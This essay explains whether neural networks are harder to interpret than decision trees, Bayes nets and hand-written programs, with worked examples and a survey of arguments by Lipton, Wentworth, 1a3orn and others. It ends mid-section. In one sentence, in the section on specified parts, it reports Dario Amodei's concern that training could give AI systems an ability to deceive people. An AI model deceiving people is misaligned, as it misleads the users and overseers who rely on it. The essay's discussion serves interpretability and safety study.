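# Are neural networks harder to interpret than other learned or programmed systems, and can a true description of a system mislead?

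## What is being compared, and what "interpretable" means

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can understand how a system produces its outputs and what its parts represent. Neural networks, the systems behind current chatbots and image recognisers, have a reputation for being harder to interpret than decision trees, probabilistic models and ordinary computer programs. Researchers disagree about whether they deserve it. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "interpretable" to mean several different properties, or compare very different systems.

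### Five systems for one job

*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) gives the example of estimating how likely it is that a card purchase is fraudulent. The estimate uses four facts: whether the card was used to buy petrol in the last 24 hours, whether it was used to buy jewellery in that time, and the holder's age band and sex. All five kinds of system in the dispute could make this estimate.

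A linear model codes each fact as a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁·petrol + w₂·jewellery + w₃·age + w₄·sex + b

Logistic regression, a common variant, converts z to a probability using a fixed S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The whole model consists of five numbers.

A decision tree reaches its output by a sequence of tests, each on an input. A tree for detecting card fraud might first test whether the card was used to buy jewellery. If it was, the tree tests whether the card was also used to buy petrol, and if so, whether the holder is over 50. Every path ends in a leaf, which holds a probability of fraud.

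A Bayes net (short for Bayesian network) is a graph of variables, with probabilities that say how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. In Heckerman's example an arrow runs from Fraud to Petrol, and further arrows run from Fraud, Age and Sex to Jewellery. The missing arrows carry information too. With no arrow from Age to Petrol, the model assumes that age gives no further clue about petrol once one knows whether the purchase is fraudulent. Writing f, a, s, g and j for fraud, age, sex, petrol and jewellery, the probability of a complete case is p(f)·p(a)·p(s)·p(g|f)·p(j|f,a,s), and the probability of fraud given the rest follows by Bayes' rule:

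p(f | a,s,g,j) = p(f)·p(g|f)·p(j|f,a,s) ÷ Σ p(f′)·p(g|f′)·p(j|f′,a,s)

where the sum runs over both possibilities, fraud and no fraud. With three age bands, the full tables hold 18 free numbers. *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes a Bayes net as something "most people find easy to construct and interpret", and for this one that seems fair. It depends on the layout, though. Heckerman points out that if the analyst builds the same net by taking the variables in the order jewellery, petrol, sex, age, fraud, every variable ends up linked to every other. The tables then need 47 numbers, for the same probabilities.

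Nothing in a hand-written program has to come from data. The program might be a dozen lines that refuse a purchase if the card has bought both petrol and jewellery that day and the holder is over 50, and allow it otherwise.

A neural network computes its output by repeated multiplication and simple non-linear steps, using numbers (its weights) set by training. A tiny one for the bank could have three units, or neurons, between the inputs and the output. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the four facts and passes the result through a curved function. The output is a weighted sum of the three units' results, passed through a curved function again. This network has 19 weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many past purchases, to reduce the network's errors.

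What differs most between the five is who or what decides each ingredient.

| System | Structure | Numbers | Names of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | The analyst, by choosing the inputs | Fitting to data | The analyst's names for the inputs |
| Decision tree | Usually a learning algorithm, which picks the tests | The same algorithm | Carried over from the inputs |
| Bayes net | An expert, or a search through possible graphs | An expert, or data | An expert, or whoever inspects the result |
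| Hand-written program | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer |
| Neural network | An engineer, who picks the layers and units | Training | Inputs and outputs have names, the units between them have none |

The arrows in a Bayes net can be learned from data instead of drawn by a person. Heckerman reports a case in which a search using 10,000 randomly generated records recovered all but one arrow of a hand-built net for managing hospital ventilators. A Bayes net or a tree can therefore be as much a product of data as a neural network is.

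### Lipton's three senses of transparency

By the mid-2010s, many papers claimed their models were interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word covered several distinct ideas and separated three senses in which a model might be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it by hand in reasonable time, from the inputs and parameters to the prediction. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and the two can differ greatly. A decision tree with 20 levels of tests can have over a million leaves, yet any single case passes through only 20 tests.

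A system is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that somebody can state. A tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 has such a meaning. A weight in a linear model seems to have one too, because people read it as the strength of the link between an input and the outcome, but Lipton warns against trusting that reading. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably frail people both get vaccinated more and catch flu more, so if the model has no input for frailty, the weight on vaccination includes frailty's effect.

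Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. There is no such guarantee for deep networks (neural networks with many layers).

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts its models by Lipton's three headings. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, though it clearly fails Lipton's. Even the standard terms for clearing up the confusion are now used in different senses, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

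After separating these senses of "interpretable", Lipton argues in the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models "are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks", contrary to what most of his field assumed. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have very many inputs, and decomposability when those inputs are themselves complicated constructions. Deep trees and unwieldy rule lists have the same problems, and a compact network could be more transparent than any of them. Lipton adds that networks learn internal representations that people can visualise or cluster afterwards, which linear models mostly lack. He grants that linear models have a better record as tools for studying nature, but sees no theoretical reason why they must.

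### A linear model with 1,040 inputs

His evidence on engineered inputs comes from *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016), which used the records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. The raw data consisted of only 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output, taken at irregular times.

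Their best model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a record hour by hour and carries a memory forward. Its inputs were the 13 hourly readings plus 13 flags marking which readings were missing. Logistic regression cannot take in records of varying length, so the researchers summarised each record over four stretches of time. For each measurement in each stretch, they computed 12 statistics (such as the first value, last value, their difference, maximum and slope) and 8 more describing when staff had failed to take the measurement. This gave 4 × 13 × (12 + 8) = 1,040 inputs. Other clinical studies work the same way. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used 143 engineered inputs for its logistic regression, and *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017) used 714.

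With one weight per input per diagnosis, the linear model has about 133,000 weights. The network has about 227,000, going by the equations in the paper. Nobody can hold either set in mind at once, so neither model is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense. But a person who cares about a single diagnosis can take the linear model's 1,040 weights for it and, given the inputs, finish the sum in an afternoon. The network can't be separated by diagnosis in this way. Even for one diagnosis and the shortest stay in the data, 12 hours, it takes about 2.5 million multiplications.

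Decomposability fares worse. Heart rate now enters the linear model in 80 different forms, many of them computed over overlapping hours, so no single weight is "the effect of heart rate". Some inputs are hard to interpret even on their own. For example, the standard deviation of the missing-reading flags peaks when exactly half the readings are absent and falls off on either side, so it is hard to say what a positive weight on it would mean for a patient. Other inputs are redundant. Because the difference is the last value minus the first, one can add any amount to the weights on "first" and "difference", subtract the same amount from the weight on "last", and leave every prediction unchanged. The researchers added a penalty on large weights to the fitting, and this penalty determines which of the equivalent solutions is chosen. The model keeps its algorithmic transparency because the solution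 is unique, but the penalty that makes it unique has nothing to do with medicine.

The network's inputs are easier to read than the linear model's, which is the advantage Lipton claims for it. But the network is still not decomposable, because its weights and intermediate steps have no stated meaning. The example shows that a linear model can lose its usual advantages, which is enough to refute the claim that linear models are "strictly more interpretable". It does not support the claim that the network is clearer than the linear model.

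### Following the steps and knowing what the parts stand for

Lipton's senses of "interpretable" partly obscure the distinction between structural transparency and grounding, which causes more misunderstanding than any other. Structural transparency is whether one can follow how a system's parts combine to give an output, whatever the parts stand for. Grounding is the match between an internal part and the thing in the world that people take it to represent. Decomposability conflates the two, because a part can have a clear stated meaning that is false.

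The fraud net has plenty of structural transparency because it uses only a few small tables, some multiplication and one division. But if the bank's records mark a purchase as fraud whenever a customer disputes it, the node called Fraud tracks complaints. It will miss thefts that nobody noticed and include purchases that customers regretted and disputed. The arrows don't show this problem with the net's grounding. The word "Fraud" is a label, a human-readable name that the computation does not use.

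In one example, Heckerman labelled a variable only after he had fitted the nets containing it. He was analysing a survey of 10,318 Wisconsin high-school seniors to find what influenced their plans to attend college. The best-scoring nets contained an arrow he found suspicious, from the family's socioeconomic status straight to the child's IQ, so he tried nets with an extra, unmeasured variable, H. Two of these scored equally well and fitted much better than any net without H. In one, H is a common cause of status and IQ, and Heckerman suggests that it might be parent "quality" (the quotation marks are his). In the other, the arrow between H and status is reversed, status is again a cause of IQ, and H mainly helps to capture the ordering of the categories. The structure of both nets is fully visible, but the data do not determine what H is, and a reader who saw only the finished diagram with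 the label "parent quality" would not know that the question was open.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They reserve "interpretability" for the structure of a model and use "explainability" for the ability to connect the model to what scientists already know. For example, cosmologists use a short formula to describe how matter thins out from the centre of a dark-matter halo. They know how each parameter shapes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape. Explainability requires more than grounding, because part of a model can track something real even if nobody has a theory of it. The same general point still applies to both, since someone can follow a model without knowing what it is about.

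People who disagree about whether decision trees and programs are clearer than neural networks can both be right about the same system, because those who say they are clearer are usually thinking of structure and those who deny it are usually thinking of grounding.

### Typical systems, equal sizes, equal performance

One way to choose which systems to compare is to take typical examples as they exist today. Gambhir and colleagues do this when they rank models by structure, with few-parameter formulas such as Newton's law of gravity at the top, followed by ensembles of trees, deep networks, and finally proprietary models that outsiders cannot inspect. They warn that the ranking is subjective. They also hold that machine-learned models differ from classical ones essentially in size. If so, the ranking largely measures size.

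Comparing systems of similar size removes size as a factor. The fraud net has 18 numbers and the small neural network has 19, so both are small enough to grasp. But each number in the fraud net corresponds to a question one could ask the bank's staff, such as how often honest customers under 30 buy jewellery, whereas a weight leading into an unnamed middle unit of the neural network does not.

One can also compare systems that are equally good at the same task, but this is hard to arrange. In the hospital study, the best logistic regression on raw readings scored 0.824 on a standard accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect and guessing from how common each diagnosis is scores 0.713. Engineering the inputs raised the regression's score to 0.847, while the best network scored 0.873. The linear model's inputs were no longer readable, yet it still did not match the network, and nobody knows what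 a linear model that did would look like.

The answer may also change with scale. A reviewer of John Wentworth's 2022 forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* imagines a probabilistic program and a neural network that solve the same problem. If the program needs 5 unlabelled parameters and the network 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the program is still 1,000 times smaller, but people can understand neither.

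For someone choosing how to build a system, it seems right to compare systems that perform equally well, since a clear model that cannot do the job is not an option. Comparing typical examples of each kind is more useful to an auditor who has to examine the systems companies already run. Much of the literature switches between these two comparisons without acknowledging it.

The first question is whether neural networks are harder to interpret than other learned or programmed systems, once we fix what "interpretable" means and the basis of comparison. The second is whether a true description of a system can mislead people about whether they could ever understand it. Wentworth raised the first question by arguing that the alternatives look clear largely because of the names humans give things in them. The pseudonymous 1a3orn (2023) raised the second in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* by objecting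 to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices".

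## The case that neural networks are no harder to interpret

Wentworth and 1a3orn reach similar conclusions through arguments that don't depend on each other. Wentworth argues that working out what a node in a Bayes net stands for is the same task as working out what a neuron in a neural network stands for. 1a3orn compares whole systems rather than their parts, and argues that people probably could not have built anything with the same abilities that was much easier to interpret.

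### The sprinkler without its names

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* begins with a small Bayes net in the style of Judea Pearl, who did most to develop such models. The season affects how often it rains and how often somebody runs the garden sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement tends to be slippery. Wentworth gives no probabilities, but some invented ones show how the net works.

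Suppose the net covers only spring and summer days, in equal numbers. It rains on 40% of spring days and 10% of summer days, while the sprinkler runs on 10% of spring days and 50% of summer days. Rain alone wets the pavement with probability 0.9, the sprinkler alone with probability 0.8, and the two together always do. With neither, the pavement stays dry. Somebody who sees a wet pavement can now work out the chance that it rained. For each season, multiply the chance of the season by the chance of rain (or of no rain) and by the chance that the pavement then ends up wet:

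rain and wet = 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.2295

no rain and wet = 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.204

p(rain | wet) = 0.2295 ÷ (0.2295 + 0.204) ≈ 0.53

Before anyone looked at the pavement, the chance of rain was 25%, so seeing that it was wet roughly doubled that chance. Learning that the sprinkler was also on lowers it to 18%, since the sprinkler already explains the water and makes summer more likely. The net also handles causes. Seeing the sprinkler on, without looking at the pavement, lowers the chance of rain from 25% to 15%, because a running sprinkler suggests summer, when rain is less likely. Switching the sprinkler on by hand leaves the chance at 25%, because doing so doesn't change the season. The net looks easy to interpret because all these results agree with common sense.

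Wentworth then replaces the names with random strings. He adds that the same mathematics could describe something else, such as how well he sleeps.

| Pavement model | Random strings | Sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| Season | vq3 | Season |
| Rain | k8z | Exercise |
| Sprinkler | t0m | Room temperature |
| Wet pavement | h5r | Sleep quality |
| Slippery pavement | w2c | Productivity the next day |

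With each variable coded as 0 or 1, the chance that k8z is 1 when h5r is 1 is still 0.2295 ÷ 0.4335 = 0.53. The drop to 18% and the difference between watching the sprinkler and switching it on also stay the same. A computer finds each number by its position in a table, without using the names. If the sleep model had the same probabilities, 0.53 would be the chance that Wentworth had exercised, given that he slept well.

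Renaming the variables in any Bayes net provably leaves every output unchanged. Wentworth also says that the renamed model has "the same content", which is easier to dispute. One could reply that the names are part of the content, because without them a reader doesn't know which process the net models. The arrows and tables also stay the same, so a reader still knows that vq3 affects h5r only through k8z and t0m. This narrows down what the net could be about, though pavements and sleep both fit.

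Wentworth anticipates the objection that his test is unfair because nobody designed causal models to connect names to objects. He agrees that they weren't designed for this, but answers that connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world is what interpretability is about. His standard example is a neuron that responds reliably, and only, to trees. Someone who finds such a neuron has learned what it means. The matching task for a Bayes net is to pick a node, ignore its name and find out what it tracks in the world. Wentworth claims we are "no more (or less) able" to do this for a node called "tree" than for a neuron.

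Suppose an investigator tests both systems on photographs with and without trees, including bare trees in winter, trees at night and green objects that are not trees. If the node called "tree" actually responds to green pixels, it will miss the winter trees and react to a fence painted green. Its name gives the investigator a first guess to test, but the test still needs all the same photographs. Even if the node passes, its name doesn't explain how the system recognises a tree.

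In the terms of the previous section, Wentworth treats grounding as the whole of interpretability. His conclusion depends heavily on this choice of definition. People who care more about structure have other reasons, discussed in the next section, to prefer the Bayes net. His claim that the two tasks are equally hard is a conjecture, since he reports no attempt to do both on comparable systems.

### A warning from 1976

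Wentworth calls the names in a Bayes net "suggestively-named LISP tokens". Lisp is the programming language that many early AI researchers used. The complaint behind the phrase comes from *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in a newsletter for AI researchers in April 1976.

McDermott objected to what he called "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of a program does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his main example. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming the thing in question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding.

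He applied the same treatment to programs that stored knowledge as a web of linked words. Such a program might represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). *Truly Part of You*, an essay that introduced many readers of Wentworth's forum to the example, describes the effect of replacing one of the words with an automatically generated symbol.

The fact becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott says "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You* then replaces every word, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), and observes that nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers, and that the English names "don't grow back" once deleted.

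Wentworth's proposal to strip the names and rederive their meanings is the same test, used for a different purpose. McDermott was criticising programmers who overrated their own programs by treating a name as evidence, and he was not comparing those programs with neural networks. McDermott's example is also more extreme than the sprinkler net. The HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it, so removing its name leaves nothing from which to rederive its meaning. A sprinkler net running on real data still takes in readings from a rain gauge and a calendar. Someone who watched h5r for a few weeks would notice that it switched on whenever the pavement was wet, and could work out what to call it.

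This partly supports Wentworth, because researchers also find out what a neuron responds to by watching when it becomes active, so the two tasks do seem to be of the same kind. But the task is far easier in the sprinkler net, where people can observe every variable directly. A neural network's inputs and outputs also have names, so deleting every name from a Bayes net removes some that a neural network would keep. The fairer comparison is with a node that nobody measures, such as Heckerman's hidden variable H, whose meaning the data left open. For nodes like that, Wentworth's claim of equal difficulty looks much stronger.

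### Large programs and missing names

Wentworth has extended the argument to large programs that people write by hand, though he admits that this sounds a little like trolling. He says that variables in such programs come to mean something other than what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. The bank's fraud program from the previous section might have a variable called over_50. If the program sets this variable when the bank issues the card and never updates it, the value will be wrong for everyone who has turned 50 since. A programmer reading the rule that blocks a purchase would see nothing wrong.

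Wentworth also concedes that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system than when a person writes it. Critics replied that this concedes the main point, since training generates every neural network in use and people write most programs. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison has to hold the task fixed. A logical or probabilistic system can in principle do anything a neural network can, if only by simulating one, but not if a person has to write out its whole structure. To match a neural network, it would have to learn its structure from data, and then nobody would have named its parts. Adding the names later would be hard, because at ten seconds a node, one person would need more than 300 years without a break to name a billion nodes.

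So the names disappear when people stop building a system by hand, whatever kind of system it is. This is probably the most persuasive form of Wentworth's case, but it is narrower than his title suggests because it applies only to learned systems large enough to rival neural networks. It doesn't show that a small, hand-built Bayes net is any less clear than it seems.

Wentworth also suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning. When a node is labeled "sprinkler", people can easily assume they already know what it means, whereas with an unnamed neuron it is obvious that they don't.

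The advantage may not last, because researchers name the parts of neural networks too. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* cites a "pokemon" neuron and a "Catholicism" neuron as successes of interpretability research, and each name can mislead in the way that "sprinkler" can. Mitchell finds wishful names throughout neural network research, including "neural" and "learning". She also points to the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best systems had beaten the measured human score on that test, and headlines said machines now understood language better than people, but she thinks the test covers only a very limited version of that skill. She warns that such names can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

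### Whether intelligence needs many simple units

The weights of a large neural network come in enormous blocks. 1a3orn gives 4096 × 512 × 1024 as typical dimensions, which is over two billion numbers per block. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and others have suggested that because such blocks are unintelligible, researchers should look for a more readable way to build AI. 1a3orn thinks there probably isn't one, and also objects to the word "inscrutable", which a later section discusses.

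The argument begins with the claim that general intelligence probably requires a connectionist system, meaning a very large number of simple, uniform, connected units. The evidence comes from animals and engineering. Humans became intelligent by growing bigger brains, even though large heads make childbirth dangerous. Flying animals, which must stay light, evolved smaller neurons, so more fit in the same space. Distantly related intelligent animals also have large numbers of neurons. Engineers spent decades designing specialised systems to recognise images, transcribe speech and translate languages, and neural networks overtook those systems within a few years.

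1a3orn says that this is no proof, and that a future Newton might still produce a theory of intelligence that refutes it. But anyone who finds the record unconvincing should say what their own view predicts.

There are at least two reasons to discount the evidence from animals. First, evolution works through small changes and has no designer, so it would tend to produce systems that can improve without anybody understanding them, whether or not other designs are possible. Second, a computer is a huge collection of simple, uniform transistors, yet people run programs on it that they can read. Perhaps intelligence needs such units only in the hardware, and the software could take any form.

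The engineering record is better evidence, but it also has a weakness, because an observer in 1990 could have used 1a3orn's reasoning to dismiss neural networks. Mitchell recalls that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but failed to scale up, much like the hand-written expert systems of the time. Large datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods changed that for neural networks from around 2010. Hand-built systems have also had some later successes. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, programs without neural networks beat neural ones at a notoriously difficult video game, though one game is a long way from general intelligence.

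In discussion of the post, a critic argued that if people can turn a network's workings into something more abstract and readable, as interpretability research assumes, then the readable version exists and people might have written it directly. 1a3orn replied that a thing can exist without being findable. One can apparently convert any network built from a common type of simple unit into a decision tree that gives identical outputs, though the tree may be extremely large. For many substantial tasks, 1a3orn argued, a method that searches only for decision trees would not succeed in any practical amount of time.

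The critic's side had a good example in chess. Search methods for decision trees would also take far too long to discover how to judge a position, but programmers wrote rules for this by hand, and the rules worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. On this view, building by hand is slower than training but can work, and it would have achieved more if researchers had not abandoned it. Nobody can test that prediction, because it concerns a world in which people gave up neural networks and kept working on the alternatives. The first step of 1a3orn's argument therefore rests on evidence but remains a guess about designs that nobody has tried hard enough to build.

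### Matrices compared with brains and analogue devices

If general intelligence does need many simple units, the choice is between kinds of connectionist system. 1a3orn argues that today's networks are the easiest of the known kinds to inspect because they run on synchronous matrix operations. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and "synchronous" means that all the units in a layer compute in the same step. For the small fraud network in the previous section, an analyst could print the 19 weights and the three middle results for any purchase, then change one weight, run the same purchase again and see exactly what difference it made.

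An artificial network could imitate the brain more closely. Its units would send brief pulses at irregular times, and the strength of each connection would change with the timing of pulses from the two units it joins. Such networks are certainly possible, since brains exist, but 1a3orn expects them to be extremely hard to interpret. If the fraud network worked this way, a list of values would no longer describe its state. The analyst would need to record when each unit fired and work out which intervals between pulses mattered.

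Another option is to store the weights in physical components instead of digital files. Reading the strength of even one connection could then take a lot of work, and copying the whole system to test it elsewhere would be even harder. 1a3orn's most extreme example is a piece of cloned brain tissue in a pan, taken from the novelist Peter Watts.

This step is an engineering judgement that 1a3orn does not back with an experiment, but it is hard to disagree with. Researchers can read every number in a digital network, and no neuroscientist can do that with a living brain. The comparison covers only connectionist systems, so it has no bearing on decision trees or ordinary programs unless the first step holds. 1a3orn also accepts that some of the ways people keep suggesting to make networks more interpretable may work.

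If the judgement is right, a field that moved away from matrices to get better performance would be more likely to end up with something harder to inspect than with something easier.

### Predicting all human text

1a3orn's last claim about alternatives is that neural networks are hard to interpret mainly because of what they learn about, and hardly at all because they are networks. This could be true even if the other two claims are false, although 1a3orn considers it less likely in that case.

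To support this, the post lists cases in which researchers understood networks, or at least learned to control them. Researchers fully worked out how some small networks solve simple problems, altered a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a program trained to run through mazes by changing a single internal value. 1a3orn considers the maze work close to the high point of interpretability, "because understanding should enable control". One of the maze researchers thought an earlier wording of the post oversold the result, and estimated that in many mazes the method could send the program to about half of the possible locations.

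These cases show that being made of matrices does not make a network impossible to understand, but they leave open whether the matrices make it harder. 1a3orn acknowledges that nobody has worked out what the vast majority of weights in a model like GPT-4 do. When an interpretability researcher objected that networks are full of confusing internal arrangements that make them very hard to analyze, 1a3orn agreed that the post had sounded too cheerful and said the intended message was "possible but hard".

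1a3orn then imagines any other kind of model, trained on all human text until it predicts the next word as well as GPT-4, and thinks it obviously would not be simpler. Models develop internal representations that suit their subject. Networks that process images build detectors for lines and curves, then for eyes, then for faces. Text covers much more than images do, including things that might exist and things that never could, so a model that predicts it well has to represent something like an understanding of the whole world. 1a3orn therefore predicts, "with high confidence", that any machine-learning model that predicts text as well as current networks do will be very hard to interpret at first.

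No such rival exists, so this is a conjecture. If "any" includes every mathematically possible model, the conjecture is very likely false, because one of those models is probably simpler than GPT-4 and predicts text just as well. The claim is more plausible when limited to models that somebody could find and train.

Another thought experiment from the same discussion illustrates how a system can be complicated without being hard to inspect. Suppose a huge team of programmers wrote a chatbot as good as ChatGPT entirely in clear, well-commented code. It would have a chess engine, an algebra package, a rhyme checker for poetry and a giant list of facts. Changing one entry to say that penguins live in Canada would put penguins into its poems about Canada and take them out of its poems about Antarctica. The program would contain as much knowledge as the network, and no one person could know all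 of it, but anyone could find the entry about penguins. It is an open question whether people or machines could ever produce such a program. A later section covers experiments that try to separate how much of the difficulty comes from the subject matter and how much from the network.

### The objection from the brain

Nathan Helm-Burger, who studied neuroscience before he worked in machine learning, objected that 1a3orn had compared networks with brains at the wrong level. He agreed that individual brain cells are much harder to read than weights, but he thought brains easier to interpret as whole systems, because they consist of distinct modules whose wiring can change only a little. For example, the substantia nigra, a small region that helps to control movement, does a specific job and sits in nearly the same place in every person, and even in other species. What a scientist learns from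 one brain therefore applies to others. In a neural network, a given function can sit anywhere or spread over several layers, and it may turn up somewhere else if the network is retrained from scratch.

Helm-Burger wanted engineers to keep the matrices but connect them in fixed, deliberate ways, with narrow channels between them, rather than build artificial brains with pulsing cells.

1a3orn welcomed the idea. Modules are compatible with connectionism. For instance, one could train the part of a system that predicts the world separately from the part that judges which outcomes are good. But 1a3orn expected a limit to how modular an intelligent system could be. The substantia nigra has existed for more than half a billion years, mostly in animals that were not very clever. Cleverer animals seem to have more of the flexible, general-purpose tissue found in the human cortex, the brain's outer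 layer. 1a3orn guessed, without checking, that octopuses would fit the pattern too.

Helm-Burger thought that this exaggerated how flexible the cortex is. He said that humans enlarged particular areas, above all the front of the brain and the regions for language and abstract reasoning, rather than simply growing more cortex. He compared a brain cell to a house in San Diego with a cable running to one neighbourhood of New York. Learning can move the end of the cable by a few buildings, but never to Washington. He added that most of the recovery after a stroke comes from cells at the very edge of the damage. Another participant pointed out that fixed wiring proves little on its own, because artificial networks also have fixed connections and can learn almost anything by changing only the strengths of those connections.

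Later work gives Helm-Burger some support, but it doesn't settle how modular a highly intelligent system can be. Brain scans suggest that surprisingly few long fibres join the areas of the cortex. One estimate puts the median at about 6,200 between two areas on the same side of the brain. In a talk, *Bottlenecks in the Brain*, Helm-Burger used such findings to propose a new design for neural networks in which functions would be easier to locate. He left open whether it could compete with existing designs. *Modularity is the Bedrock* (2026), a review of research on brains and AI, treats modules as critical to humans' ability to learn efficiently and cope with new situations. If that is right, modularity may reduce ability less than 1a3orn feared, but the review is about how well systems learn, not how easily people can understand them.

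Engineers can also encourage modules without designing each one. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark trained artificial networks with a penalty for long connections, to imitate the burden of long fibres in the brain. According to IAIFI, the research institute where they did the work, the networks formed compact modules that a person can see in a diagram. This weakens 1a3orn's suggestion that the difficulty has little to do with how people build networks, since a change in training made the structure easier to see. It doesn't solve Wentworth's problem, because the modules have no labels and someone still has to find out what each one stands for.

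## The case that structured models and programs are easier to interpret

A diagram of a system's modules is useful even before anyone has named them, because it shows which parts of the system can affect which others. People who find structured systems easier to interpret are mostly thinking of this kind of knowledge. They can accept Wentworth's point about labels and still prefer a Bayes net, a decision tree or a program.

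### What a known structure rules out

The bank's fraud net shows how much one can learn from arrows alone. Written as odds, Bayes' rule splits its estimate into three factors:

odds of fraud = prior odds × [p(g|fraud) ÷ p(g|no fraud)] × [p(j|fraud,a,s) ÷ p(j|no fraud,a,s)]

Age and sex appear only in the last factor, so an auditor can state two facts without seeing any of the 18 probabilities. A petrol purchase multiplies the odds by the same amount for a customer of 20 and a customer of 70, and age makes no difference until the bank knows whether the card bought jewellery. In the small neural network for the same job, each of the three middle units mixes all four inputs, so the effect of petrol could depend on age. To be certain that it doesn't, the auditor could run all 24 combinations of inputs. That is easy here, but 40 yes-or-no inputs would give about a trillion combinations.

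One critic of Wentworth's post argued that a system running inference on a Bayes net has less room for dangerous computations, so there is less to inspect. Wentworth restated the argument in a stronger form. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on some enormous Bayes net, that would be huge progress, even if nobody could interpret the Bayes net. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly knows this much from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he at least partially accepted it.

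His reservation was that a Bayes net, considered apart from the algorithm that runs on it, has much the same structure as a neural network. Both are circuits in which each part depends directly only on the parts wired into it. A big enough Bayes net may also rule out very little. If its tables contain only 0s and 1s, each node can act as a logic gate, and enough logic gates can reproduce any neural network that runs on a digital computer. The fraud net rules out so much because it has few arrows, and a net with a billion learned nodes might not rule out as much.

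Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that people wrote and understand the code that trains and runs a language model. Only the content that training stores in the weights is unreadable, and he expects the same of any rival to neural networks. He also doubts that knowing the format of the stored content would help with the distinctions that matter most for safety, such as the one between advising a person and manipulating them. He may be right about safety, but an inference algorithm is more informative than the code that runs a neural network. The algorithm shows that every stored number is a probability and how each answer follows from those numbers, while the code shows only that the network multiplies, adds and applies a nonlinear function.

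### Parts built to a specification

Another critic thought that how easily people can interpret a system depends on how its parts come about. A company building a self-driving car can train one part to predict lane boundaries, check its predictions against boundaries that people have marked, and pass them to a separate planner. People can then test that part against their own definition of a lane. The company can instead train a single system end to end, from camera to steering wheel, and score only the driving. This training keeps whatever internal quantities improve the driving, and perhaps none of them corresponds to a lane.

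In an ordinary control program, the value called "sprinkler" might come from a sensor on the valve. If the sensor breaks, the value is wrong, but a technician can find out why. An end-to-end system might learn to overrule the sensor when other readings make its value implausible. This could make the system more reliable, but its owners would struggle to work out when it overrules the sensor. Programmers can also prepare for events that appear in no training data. For example, well-written networking code often handles error codes that the operating system doesn't produce yet. When the vendor introduces one, a programmer can read the program and confirm that it handles the new error.

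The commenter who gave these examples had trained a small neural network to imitate a physical system. Guaranteeing smooth behaviour in regions without data was trivial with simple formulas but took considerable effort with a sufficiently complex network.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks training could lead AI systems to develop an ability to deceive people "in a way that ordinary deterministic software never will". If developers didn't know that training would produce this ability, they wouldn't have written a specification for it.

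Wentworth conceded the point about specified parts "quantitatively". He agreed that a probabilistic model of the same system will be more interpretable, or will let people handle a more complex system at the same level of interpretability. But he still thinks that most of the work for both kinds of model lies in grounding. His critic replied that the difference was mostly one of degree for learned probabilistic models, and that it wasn't clear whether it was large or important. The critic also expected specified parts to reduce performance, because end-to-end training is powerful. By the end of the exchange, both accepted that probabilistic models had an advantage in interpretability, and they disagreed at most about its size.

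### Turning other models into trees

A program-synthesis researcher complained that Wentworth's argument lacked examples, and offered one: Osbert Bastani's work on extracting decision trees from other models. The researcher asked whether anyone would claim that such a tree is no more interpretable than the model it came from.

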